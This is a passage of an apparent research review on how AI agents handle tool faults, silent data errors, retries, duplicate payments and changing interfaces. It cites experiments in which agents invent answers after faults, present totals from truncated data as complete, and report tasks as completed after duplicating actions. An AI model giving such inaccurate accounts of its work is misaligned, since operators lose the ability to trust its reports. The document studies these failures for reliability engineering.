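This follows the study's pseudocode, where retries are automatic. In the accompanying text, the agent does the retrying, which would be a harder test.

If a run makes ten tool calls and each has a 2.1% chance of a fault, about 19% of runs will have at least one fault, and about 2% will have one that isn't loud. In one pass through the 26 airline tasks, that averages about five runs with any fault and half a run with one that isn't loud. Even if every fault made its run fail, the agents would keep 81% of their normal accuracy. Most kept close to 100%, so they probably did recover from many of the faults they met, but they had few opportunities to fail.

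ToolMaze planned at least one fault for every task, and the agent had to handle it without automatic retries. Dividing the success rate with faults by the success rate without them gives a number comparable to Princeton's fault robustness. For loud, transient faults, the kind Princeton mostly used, this ratio was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.97 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so at least one model in ToolMaze also scored near the ceiling. For silent, transient faults, the ratio was 0.07 for Claude and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

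Whether a fault is permanent also matters. Changing loud faults from transient to permanent lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio from 0.97 to 0.50. Nearly all of MCP-Injector's faults were permanent, while Princeton's tests included no permanent faults.

*AgentCheck* (2026) provides separate evidence on silent faults. It used one fault injector to test five agents, which ran on Gemini (in two harnesses), DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent faced four types of failed tool call and four types of silent fault, in which the tool returned flawed data. The agents passed 92% of the tests with failed calls and 48% of those with flawed data. The Llama agent also did badly on some failed calls, passing only 3 of 10 tests for one type.

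Loud, transient faults can also do harm if there are enough of them. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) randomly rejected 10% or 30% of the tool calls Qwen3.5-122B-A10B made while filling gaps in a course timetable. The model's scores fell at 10% and fell further at 30%. It averaged 156 steps per task across the whole benchmark, so if each step was one call, a 10% rejection rate would mean about 16 failures per task. A ten-call Princeton run would average 0.2 failures. The paper reports losses at every level of length and difficulty, but it had only one task for each combination, so the pattern within those levels is uncertain.

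These differences could account for most of the gap between Princeton's results and the others. They don't fully explain why loud, transient faults hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance so much in ToolMaze. Princeton's automatic retries are a likely reason for the remaining difference, because the agent didn't have to decide to retry, but nobody has tested this directly. The tasks, prompts and harnesses also differed.

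A direct test would keep Princeton's airline tasks, models and harness, and change only the faults. Each run, except for controls with no faults, would have exactly one fault, in a tool the task needs. The test would compare loud with silent faults, transient with permanent ones, and automatic retries with retries left to the agent. Its grader would need to accept an honest report when the task has become impossible. If the explanation above is right, agents should stay near the ceiling on loud, transient faults with automatic retries and do much worse on silent ones. If they also handle silent faults well, something about ToolMaze's tasks or instructions must have caused the difference. Detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 70% would take about 290 independent runs per condition, more than twice the 130 runs from five attempts at each of the 26 tasks.

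Even a perfect fault test wouldn't directly give a success rate for production, because most runs in service may meet no fault at all. A shop has to weight the results by its own fault rates. Suppose 5% of its runs meet a loud, transient fault, 0.5% a loud, permanent one and 0.5% a silent one. With the success rates of the unwarned Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ToolMaze, and treating the silent fault as permanent, overall success would be

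0.94 × 77% + 0.05 × 49% + 0.005 × 27% + 0.005 × 6% ≈ 75%

Faults would lower the shop's success rate by only two percentage points, and automatic retries could recover most of that. But a wrong refund and an unanswered request count the same in a success rate, and silent faults are more likely to cause the wrong refund. They are also the hardest to count, because the tool's log shows a normal response. To estimate how often they happen, the shop would have to compare a sample of tool results with the original records.

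## Experiments on silent tool failures and recovery

When a tool failure stops an agent from finishing a task, the agent can still report the problem so the shop's staff can take over. If it gives a confident wrong answer instead, nobody has a reason to check. Most fault tests score both outcomes as failures, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) counts them separately.

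### Real files and real errors

RetryRealistic, the test environment that Kaynar and colleagues built, gives agents a temporary folder of real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks needs two to seven tool calls and has a known answer, with a second way to reach it if the first tool fails.

The researchers use nine types of fault. Three are transient: timeouts, network errors and locked databases. Each retry after one of these has a 50% chance of success. The other six last for the whole run: denied permissions, missing logins, missing files, crashed scripts, malformed output and partial results. Some of the errors are genuine. For a permission error, for example, the researchers remove access to the file, so the operating system blocks attempts to open it.

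Each agent attempted each task three times with every fault that applied to that task, for 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the known answers. In the table, an invented answer states a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and an honest failure reports that the data was unavailable or gives no result.

| Agent | Invented answer | Honest failure | Correct |
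|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were correct about equally often, so their success rates don't show that they failed differently. About half of Haiku's failures were invented answers, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's.

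Some of these failures had causes other than the faults. Agents make some mistakes even when every tool works, and those mistakes are counted here as invented answers. In 118 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The differences between faults are therefore more informative than the overall rates.

### How half a file becomes a wrong total

In one run, the agent had to report the total revenue in a set of records, which was $48,750. The fault cut the file short, so the tool returned half of the rows and no error. The agent added up those rows and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", missing $16,750, or about a third of the revenue. The log recorded the tool call as successful, and the agent's addition was correct. The only false part of its answer was the claim that the total covered every row.

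Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning the agent accepts bad data the first time it appears and bases an answer on it. They contrast this with another possible explanation, that agents make things up after several failed attempts.

The differences between faults support their explanation. Agents invented answers in 38.3% of runs with partial results, compared with 15.3% for permission errors and 13.2% for missing logins. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because in 101 of the 324 partial-result runs the fault either never occurred or changed nothing. If agents invented answers in those runs at the overall average of 17.3%, they did so in about 48% of the runs where data was actually incomplete. Malformed output, which is easier to recognize as bad, led to invented answers in only 16.4% of runs.

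Different faults can affect different tasks, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison that changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. This is the best evidence that the content of the response matters, but the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fell only from 37% to 33%, so it evidently had another problem besides partial data.

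*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. It also reports that this rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response signals the failure.

### Whether agents notice

An agent that gives a wrong answer after a tool fault may have missed the problem or seen it and carried on. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed the fault separately from whether they answered correctly. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. Each faulted run had one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a silently altered value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a standard and a reasoning version. Another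 language model read what the agent wrote after the fault and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with loud faults, 58.8% of runs with altered values, and 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the faulted runs, they noticed only about 44% of the altered values and 88% of the loud faults.

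The reasoning versions noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than the standard ones. This seems to conflict with another of Kaynar and colleagues' results. When they stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed at about 45.5%. However, Kaynar and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared pairs of related models. Kraishan also counted only what the agents wrote, so a fault that a reasoning model spotted but didn't mention counted as missed. The 9.3-point difference was clearest in Qwen3 and may not be general.

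Agents recovered about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%). However, this comparison mixes different faults, and within one type of fault, noticing did go with somewhat better recovery. The measure of recovery also misses some harm. A run counts as a recovery if the simulated services end up in the same state as in a run without a fault, so an agent that gives a customer a wrong price it has read can still count as having recovered.

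### Do retries prevent invented answers?

In RetryRealistic's runs with lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times invented answers less often (7.0% of 129 runs) than agents that retried at most once (20.7% of 1,322 runs). This doesn't show that retrying caused the difference.

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers counted retries. They counted a retry only when the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed, and a partial result looks like a success. Nearly all runs with partial or malformed data therefore fall in the low-retry group, whatever the agent did. Removing all 648 of them from that group lowers its rate to about 14%. Among permission and login errors alone, the rate was between 11% and 15% no matter how often the agent retried.

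The agents that retried most usually ended by reporting failure, and they were correct in only 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for the low-retry group. The high-retry agents may have faced the tasks where another approach was hardest to find, which would explain both the retries and the honest reports of failure.

The experiment can't show whether retrying helps when a tool returns partial results. Agents repeated the faulty call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, and each repeat returned the same kind of bad data. To test whether retrying itself has an effect, the harness would have to force a retry in a random half of the runs, including some where the second response is complete.

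### Remedies that need an error, and remedies that check the data

Some remedies, such as automatic retries and changes to how the error reaches the model, act only when they detect an error. *AgentCheck* tested retries, and Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested changes to how the error reaches the model on 13 open models. Other remedies examine the data itself. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, attached notices to suspicious tool results, and Kaynar and colleagues checked the agent's final answer against what the tools had returned.

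| Remedy | Where it helped most | Where it helped little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry (*AgentCheck*) | Timeouts: passes rose from 3 to 10 out of 10 | Stale data: 4 passes before, 3 after |
| Guidance in a new message (Woo and colleagues) | ToolMaze's loud faults: success rose 14.2 points for 7–8B models and 10.5 for 32–70B models | Kraishan's tasks: no measurable change |
| Notices on suspicious results (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | ToolMaze's silent faults: success rose from 10.9% to 28.1% | Faults modelled on real incidents: no change in success |
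| Supervisor and answer checks (Kaynar and colleagues) | All faults: invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% | Partial results: 38.3% before, 32.1% after |
| Instruction not to invent values (Kaynar and colleagues) | Permission errors: invented answers fell from 15% to 6% | Partial results: 38% before, 40% after |

AgentCheck's retry results are for one agent, which used Llama-3.3-70B. Stale data arrives without an error, so it never triggers a retry. Retries raised passes on permission errors from 3 to 10, but this overstates their benefit because AgentCheck breaks a single call and lets the next one through. In production, a retry won't restore a missing permission.

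Woo and colleagues observed that models often respond badly to an error placed in the usual tool message. After a temporary error, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers restated the error in a separate note and added one sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should work, those five models nearly always responded correctly.

The position of the note mattered too. With the usual error message, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors it couldn't fix. When the researchers deleted the failed call from the conversation and added the note, it stopped after only 2%. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped after 100%. The software that adds these notes must first recognize the error, and it gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's loud faults. Silent faults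 produce no error message for it to recognize.

Outcome Monitors learns rules from runs in which the tools worked, such as "this price is always positive". When a result breaks a rule, the software adds a notice that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the notice. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that the notice had no effect without the list of tools, and that restoring the list raised success by 11.4 points.

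False alarms could be a problem in production. In an audit on difficult ToolMaze tasks, the detector flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of good results. If 0.5% of tool results were bad, the detector would flag about 40 bad results and 138 good ones in every 10,000, so more than three-quarters of its notices would be wrong. In an experiment without faults, the notices helped in five tasks and hurt in five others, leaving the overall success rate unchanged.

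*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a stricter approach, in which the harness withholds suspicious values from the agent. An unprotected agent gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. A warning lowered this only to 70.1%, and adding permission to answer "cannot be determined" lowered it to 18.2%. Withholding the suspicious value lowered it to 1.7%, because the agent declined to answer rather than finding the right value.

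Kaynar and colleagues' system, the Monitor, checks the final answer in stages. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and sends the answer back if none of them appears. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent received. A language model then checks whether the answer addresses the original question. Without that last check, invented answers fell only to 13.4%. The Monitor also uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, to give advice during the run, so the improvement may not come entirely from the code checks.

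The $32,000 answer would pass the recalculation, because it is the correct sum of the rows the tool returned. The advice during the run probably wouldn't help either, since it starts only after an error. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial results, the Monitor never acted.

### When a retry pays twice

Retrying is safe when a tool reads a file, but it can do harm when a tool sends money or messages. Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service for a refund and gets no reply before the time limit. The request may never have arrived, the service may have paid and lost the confirmation, or it may still be processing the payment. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. A retry completes the refund in the first case but could pay the customer twice in the other two, so *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes a retry that happens to work from one that was justified by the available information.

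If a shop issues 10,000 refunds a month at $40 each, 2% of the requests time out, and half of those have already gone through, automatic retries could cost it $4,000 a month in duplicate refunds.

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but adding $40 to a customer's balance isn't. A service can make a payment request safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended action. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result instead of paying again.

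The key must stay the same on every retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent, the action, the action's details and the time period. This method could fail if a retry falls in the next time period and gets a new key.

Preventing a second payment doesn't tell the shop whether the first one happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these two problems separately by interrupting actions such as adding alerts and updating tickets. The full system recorded each action before sending it, gave it a fixed key and, after a crash, asked the target service what had happened. It repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler systems repeated 117. When Xu removed the check with the target service, the system still repeated no actions, but it couldn't determine the outcome after any of the 100 crashes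 that followed a completed action.

Because of this protection, the full system handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The experiment replayed 96 saved model responses, so it measured the surrounding software, not the models' own decisions about when to retry.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested those decisions in 25,930 runs with simulated services. The six strongest models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, these models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. The task instructions asked for each action to happen exactly once, which made agents more careful.

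Agents that checked before retrying still duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the first request was in progress. They looked for the action, found nothing and sent a second request, and then the first one went through. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking brought exactly-once success to 99%. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour brought it to only 84%.

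Idempotency keys worked better. When Li made them available for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate for late requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models. Automatic retries by the harness lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because they repeated actions before the model could check. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

The risk of retrying also depends on the service. In Li's simulation, the billing service ignores a repeated refund, but the email service sends every repeated message. A shop should find out how its own payment service handles repeated requests before it turns on automatic retries.

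### Grading what the agent did

Kaynar and colleagues first tried to label the agents' behaviour with categories such as "retry loop", "drift" and "fabrication". Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 216 runs and chose the same category in 67% of them. When the same models compared the agents' final answers with the known answers and sorted them into three outcomes, they agreed on 94%.

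Some agreement happens by chance, especially with fewer categories. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two judges, measured by kappa, was 0.58 for the behaviour labels and 0.91 for the outcomes. Both judges could check outcomes against a known answer, but behaviour labels can overlap. An agent may retry several times, drift from the question and then invent a number, and each judge has to decide which of these matters most.

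Behaviour labels can work if they are simple. In Kraishan's experiment, agreement between a person and a model rose from a kappa of 0.47 with three labels to 0.69 with two. Agreement was higher for AgentCheck's four recovery labels, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.87 between the model and two human annotators. Judges can agree and still be wrong, particularly when both are Claude models that may make the same mistakes.

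Comparing an agent's answer with a known answer can show that it is wrong, but not whether the agent made up the number or correctly added incomplete data. These two errors need different fixes. For actions, checking only the final state can miss a customer who was charged twice and later refunded. Li's grader avoids this problem by checking a log of every action the services carried out.

### Wrong values that look right

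With some silent faults, the tool's response contains a clue that something is wrong. In one AgentCheck test, five agents had to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Although the response included the year, three agents presented the old number as current. The other two gave the newer figure.

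Without the year, nothing in the response would have revealed the failure. The same is true of the revenue total if a file cut in half looks exactly like a complete file with half as many rows. An agent that sees only those rows has no basis for answering differently in the two cases, so it must be wrong in one or decline to answer in both. However well it reasons, it needs other information to tell them apart, such as the expected number of rows or the same total from another system.

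Automatic detectors also tend to miss errors inside plausible text. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their detector on faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen its rules. It caught 25 of 30 errors that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 errors inside plausible text.

A second source helps only if the same fault doesn't affect it. A backup copy of an outdated database will contain the same outdated value. In Li's experiment, agents that checked for a completed action before repeating it still created duplicates in 13.4% of runs when the search tool returned out-of-date results, compared with 0.8% when its results were up to date.

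Checking everything twice would be slow and expensive, so a shop has to decide which values to check. If 0.5% of order records are silently wrong and each error would cost $40, a check that always catches the error is worth at most 20 cents per record. For a $4,000 refund, the same check is worth up to $20. A fault test could measure whether agents check more carefully when more money is at stake by giving them matched pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, that look identical. Agents couldn't identify the wrong response by looking at it, so their scores would depend on whether they consult a second source when the amount is large.

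## Experiments that change websites, tool interfaces and software libraries

When a supplier renames a field or moves a button, the tool still works but the agent has to use it differently, so retrying doesn't help. As in tests with reworded requests, researchers keep the goal and the correct result fixed. They change the website, tool interface or software library and attribute the difference in success to that change. If a refund agent's success rate falls from 80% to 70% when the lookup tool's "order_id" field becomes "order_ref", and chance doesn't explain the fall, the new name caused it.

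The agent may have lost those ten points because it was used to the old interface, or because the new one is harder even for an agent that has never seen the old one. Most of these experiments can't separate these two explanations.

### Three websites in six versions

For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on archived web pages. Versions 1 and 2 imitate the early web, where a search box might sit at the bottom of the page. Version 5 has the icons and pop-up advertisements of today's sites, and versions 3 and 4 cover the years in between. Version 6 is mostly a plain, minimal design. The articles, products and 231 goals are the same in all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. People completed 97.1% of the test tasks in every version.

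Some agents read text, either the page's HTML or its accessibility tree (the outline browsers prepare for screen readers). Others saw screenshots, either plain or with numbered labels on clickable items. The table shows success rates (%) before any extra training.

| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
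| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B, labelled screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

With labelled screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%. The rate varied much less when the model read text, and much of that variation could be chance. Each rate comes from about 309 runs (103 test goals, three times each), so six rates near 24% would typically spread over as much as 6 points even if the version made no difference. Gemma's success rates with plain screenshots were stable but low.

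Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, gives better evidence about the effect of familiarity. Ishmam and Marino trained the text model Qwen-3 4B on successful runs from a single version. After training on version 1, it succeeded on 23.0% of tasks in version 1 but only 9.7% in version 5. After training on version 5, it succeeded on 20.1% in version 5 and 13.6% in version 1. Each trained agent did best on the version it was trained on, so the losses can't all come from one version being harder. Training on one version raised the agent's success rate by about one percentage point on that version and lowered it by as much as ten on others.

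Training on all six versions raised the same model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. People refined one plan per task, and a teacher agent followed it on each version of the site to produce the training examples. But the variety of versions explains only part of the gain. The model also learned from the teacher's written reasoning, plans and notes, and when the researchers trained it on the teacher's actions alone, its success rate with six versions was 18.5%. The model that reached 37.7% had also trained on every version used in the test. The gain was smaller on an unseen design, where an agent trained on versions 1 to 5 scored 29.7% on version 6, compared with 23.0% for the untrained model. That agent had about five times as many examples as one trained on a single version, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more versions from the effect of more examples.

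All these models are open and fairly small (4 to 12 billion parameters), and the best untrained one succeeded on only 29.2% of tasks. The versions also span decades of web design, but a shop's agent is more likely to encounter a redesign of a modern site.

### New layouts and new rules for clicking

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten simulated websites. The agents received both screenshots and page code, and their score was the share of checkpoints they passed.

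Moving, resizing and rotating parts of the page lowered the models' scores by 4.5 to 13.4 points. Cluttering the page code with decoys and broken-up text lowered them by 2.1 to 5.9 points. Scores fell much further, by 18.9 to 32.1 points, when some buttons needed a double click instead of a single one. GPT-5.2's score fell from 55.5% to 23.4%, and a notice on the page explaining the new rule raised it only to 29.0%. Computer science students completed every task under every condition.

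Few real websites are likely to switch to double clicks, so these figures don't predict what a typical redesign would do. GPT-5.2 used an average of 95.7 of its 100 permitted steps in that condition, so some runs might have succeeded with more steps.

Purely technical changes seem to matter less. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a test that shuffled the hidden labels in the page code of WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The paper's own agent lost 2.1 points, and two others lost at most 4.4.

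### Outdated descriptions, renamed parameters and extra tools

An agent that calls tools directly doesn't see a page, but it does read each tool's name, description and list of parameters. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested three kinds of change to this text. In the refund example, they might look like this:

| Part of the interface | Before | After |
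|---|---|---|
| Description | "Finds an order." | "Finds an order. Example: order_id = 1182." |
| Required parameter | order_id (text) | order_ref (text) |
| Available tools | find_order | find_order, search_past_orders |

The new description is outdated because its example uses the old parameter name. The added tool is a distractor whose description overlaps with the right tool's. The behavior of find_order hasn't changed.

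The main experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 dialogues that each called for one tool. Outdated descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, renamed parameters by 0.7, one added distractor tool by 4.7, and all three changes together by 5.0. Four measurements with the original interface ranged from 75.7% to 76.7%, so the losses from descriptions and renaming could be noise. The distractor's effect may be specific to this test, because each dialogue originally came with only one tool and the distractor gave the model a choice. An agent that already has 20 tools might react differently to one more.

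Chattopadhyay and colleagues then added a program that checks each call against the current interface. If the call doesn't specify a tool, the program first prompts the model to pick one from the list. If a required field is missing or the structure is wrong, it sends the errors back to the model to correct. This raised accuracy under the changed interface from 71.7% to 81.3%. On a second set of 200 requests, with stronger changes, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. Simply prompting the model again, in separate runs, gave 72.7% on the first set and 61.0% on the second.

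The repairs fixed 52 of the 67 answers that the changes had broken and didn't break any answer that was still right. They also corrected 22 mistakes that the model had made with the original interface, so the overall gains are larger than the recovery from the changes. The program can't detect a well-formed call with the wrong order number, but only two of the 67 broken answers had this kind of error.

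The program's benefit depends on the model. Llama-4-Scout often failed to name a tool, and the program recovered only one of the model's 11 broken answers. The changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by only 2.5 points, so there was little to repair. These tests used single calls, and an agent may be more vulnerable when it has to plan a sequence of them.

### Toolsets that keep changing

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks, which needed 4.4 tool calls on average. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the code of 123 tool servers in up to five rounds, adding, replacing and removing tools and revising their descriptions. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original tools and with the versions that existed after three and five rounds. The tools did not change during a task. Another model graded the work from 1 to 10.

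After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18, a drop of about 14% for each. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell only 5%. The weakest models' scores hardly changed, but they were already low.

In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted city names, and the agent originally found every train in one search. A revised description of the tool mentioned that another tool could supply station codes. City names still worked, but the new description led the agent to look up the codes and search between just two stations, so it missed the other trains.

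This may explain why description changes mattered more here than in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, where the correct call needed no new plan. Liu and colleagues estimate that description updates lowered scores by 0.81 points out of 10 and new tools by 0.96. These figures are rough because, when a server had several changes, they divided the loss equally among the changes.

The results also don't show that agents failed to adapt, because the agents had no memory of the original tools and read the current descriptions on every run. The researchers had written the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that the original tools could solve, which gives those tools an advantage. Three models also scored 4% to 12% lower on real older releases of some servers than on the current releases, probably because the tasks suited the version they were written for. A fairer test would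 write half its tasks for the early version and half for the late one, and run all of them on both.

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers six successive versions of a much larger collection of tools across 42 areas of work. New versions rename, split or merge tools, and may remove the old ones or keep them alongside their replacements. The best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness. GPT-5.5 scored 31.7% with the benchmark's standard setup.

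Those scores measure both adaptation and the ability to find the right tool in a large catalogue, which is hard even when nothing changes. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded more often when given only the relevant current tools. Saved skills helped at first but helped less reliably after later changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) also studies this problem.

*Δτ-Bench* can also show when an agent misses improvements to its tools. If a shop adds one tool that does the work of three, an agent that keeps using the old three still succeeds but makes more calls than it needs to. In Codex's successful runs, the shortest known route took on average 64% as many calls as the agent made. However, the success measure requires every correct change to the database without penalizing extra ones, so an agent that refunds both the right customer and a wrong one would pass.

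### Repairs that pass the checks and are still wrong

Coding agents often have to repair a program after an update to the software it depends on. Some updates cause an error, but others change a result without causing one. For example, Python's sum() function now adds floating-point numbers more accurately, so new totals may not match those in an old ledger.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. A model received the release notes, the old program and a typical input with its correct output, then repaired the program. A check ran the repaired program before release, and tests on hidden inputs showed whether it was actually correct.

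In the main experiment, each repair was a choice among prepared code fragments, so the researchers could test every possible repair. A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one "edge input", written from the release notes to test the change, lowered this to 6.5% without rejecting more correct repairs. The 41.0% figure depends on which wrong repairs are available, and it fell to 27.8% when the researchers added more options.

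They also let three models write whole programs:

| Model | Wrong programs accepted, typical inputs | With edge input | Attempts ending in a wrong release, typical inputs | With edge input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65.3% | 11.3% | 22.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% | 8.2% | 5.8% |

The acceptance rates cover only wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, wrote only 23 of these, so its rates are imprecise. But its mistakes seem rarer and harder to catch than the other models'. With the edge input, it even had the highest rate of wrong releases, partly because the other models more often returned unusable output, which the check never released.

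Letting a model check its own work was less reliable. When gpt-oss-20b wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs, its tests rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs because its expected outputs were wrong. Chen and colleagues got the expected outputs for their edge inputs by running the old program on the old software, which works whenever the correct result hasn't changed.

This task may be easier with public libraries than with a company's private tools. GPT-5.6-luna fixed 37 of 45 Python tasks on its first attempt, with or without the release notes. The model may have learned about the changes during training or worked them out from the task.

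### What fixed goals leave out

Experiments that keep the user's goal fixed can measure the effect of a software change, but they don't test changes in what users ask for. A shop might redesign its website in the same week it starts selling furniture, so its agent would face unfamiliar pages and unfamiliar delivery questions at the same time. *TimeWarp* and *MCPEvol-Bench* combine several changes to the site or tools, but they keep the requests the same and don't add faults such as outages.

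Researchers also choose how often each change occurs in these experiments. Liu and colleagues compared 9,273 releases of 515 public tool servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest release. Revised descriptions and new tools were among the most common changes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked 11 entries in the change logs of Notion and Stripe. Nine resembled the three changes they tested and two were larger redesigns, but 11 entries are too few to estimate how often each kind of change occurs.

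To turn a test result into an expected loss, a shop needs the frequency of a change and the time it takes to fix the agent:

average loss over a year = changes per year × days until fixed / 365 × loss in points

If four changes a year each lower the agent's score by 20 points, and staff fix the agent within three days each time, the average loss over the year is about 0.7 points. If each fix takes 30 days, the average loss is 6.6 points.

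### Live websites

On live websites, changes occur at their natural rate and in their natural combinations. Live sites also give an agent a wider range of situations to handle than simulated sites or saved copies do. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that simulated sites have few designs and types of interaction, and that saved copies of real sites limit where the agent can go.

A tester can't run a test on live websites twice under identical conditions. If an agent's score falls between March and June, the agent may be worse, the sites may be harder to use, or some tasks may have become impossible. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks on real websites expired within a year. On that sample, a perfect agent's score would fall from 100% to 88%.

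Grading can also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) notes that graders which look for particular steps on a website become unreliable when the site changes. Some benchmarks avoid this by asking only questions whose answers never change, which excludes questions about current prices and tasks where the agent has to do something instead of finding an answer.

Live benchmarks need regular maintenance. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises to periodically check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, replace broken tasks with similar ones, and archive every version of the benchmark. The archive preserves the tasks and grading rules but not the websites, so nobody can rerun an old test exactly.

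Testers can still compare two agents on live sites by running them at the same time, ideally in alternating order, although a site may show different pages to different visitors. They can also put software between the agent and the site to add outages or altered content, as *WAREX* (2025) does. A shop can do better with its own website by keeping working copies of the current site and the planned redesign, and running the same requests on both before customers see the change. It can't do that with a supplier's website, where it may learn of a redesign only when the agent starts to fail.

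## Experiments with task streams: does the agent learn and retain?

Most of the agents in the interface experiments kept nothing from one run to the next. An agent with a memory might do better after a redesign, because it can note where a button has moved. It could also do worse, because it keeps looking in the old place. A benchmark of isolated tasks can't show either effect, because the harness clears the agent's memory before each task. Apart from chance, the agent handles its hundredth refund as well as its first.

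To measure learning, testers use a stream of tasks:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. It receives feedback, such as a grade or an error message.
3. It updates its memory or its skills (saved procedures).
4. It takes the updated memory into the next task.

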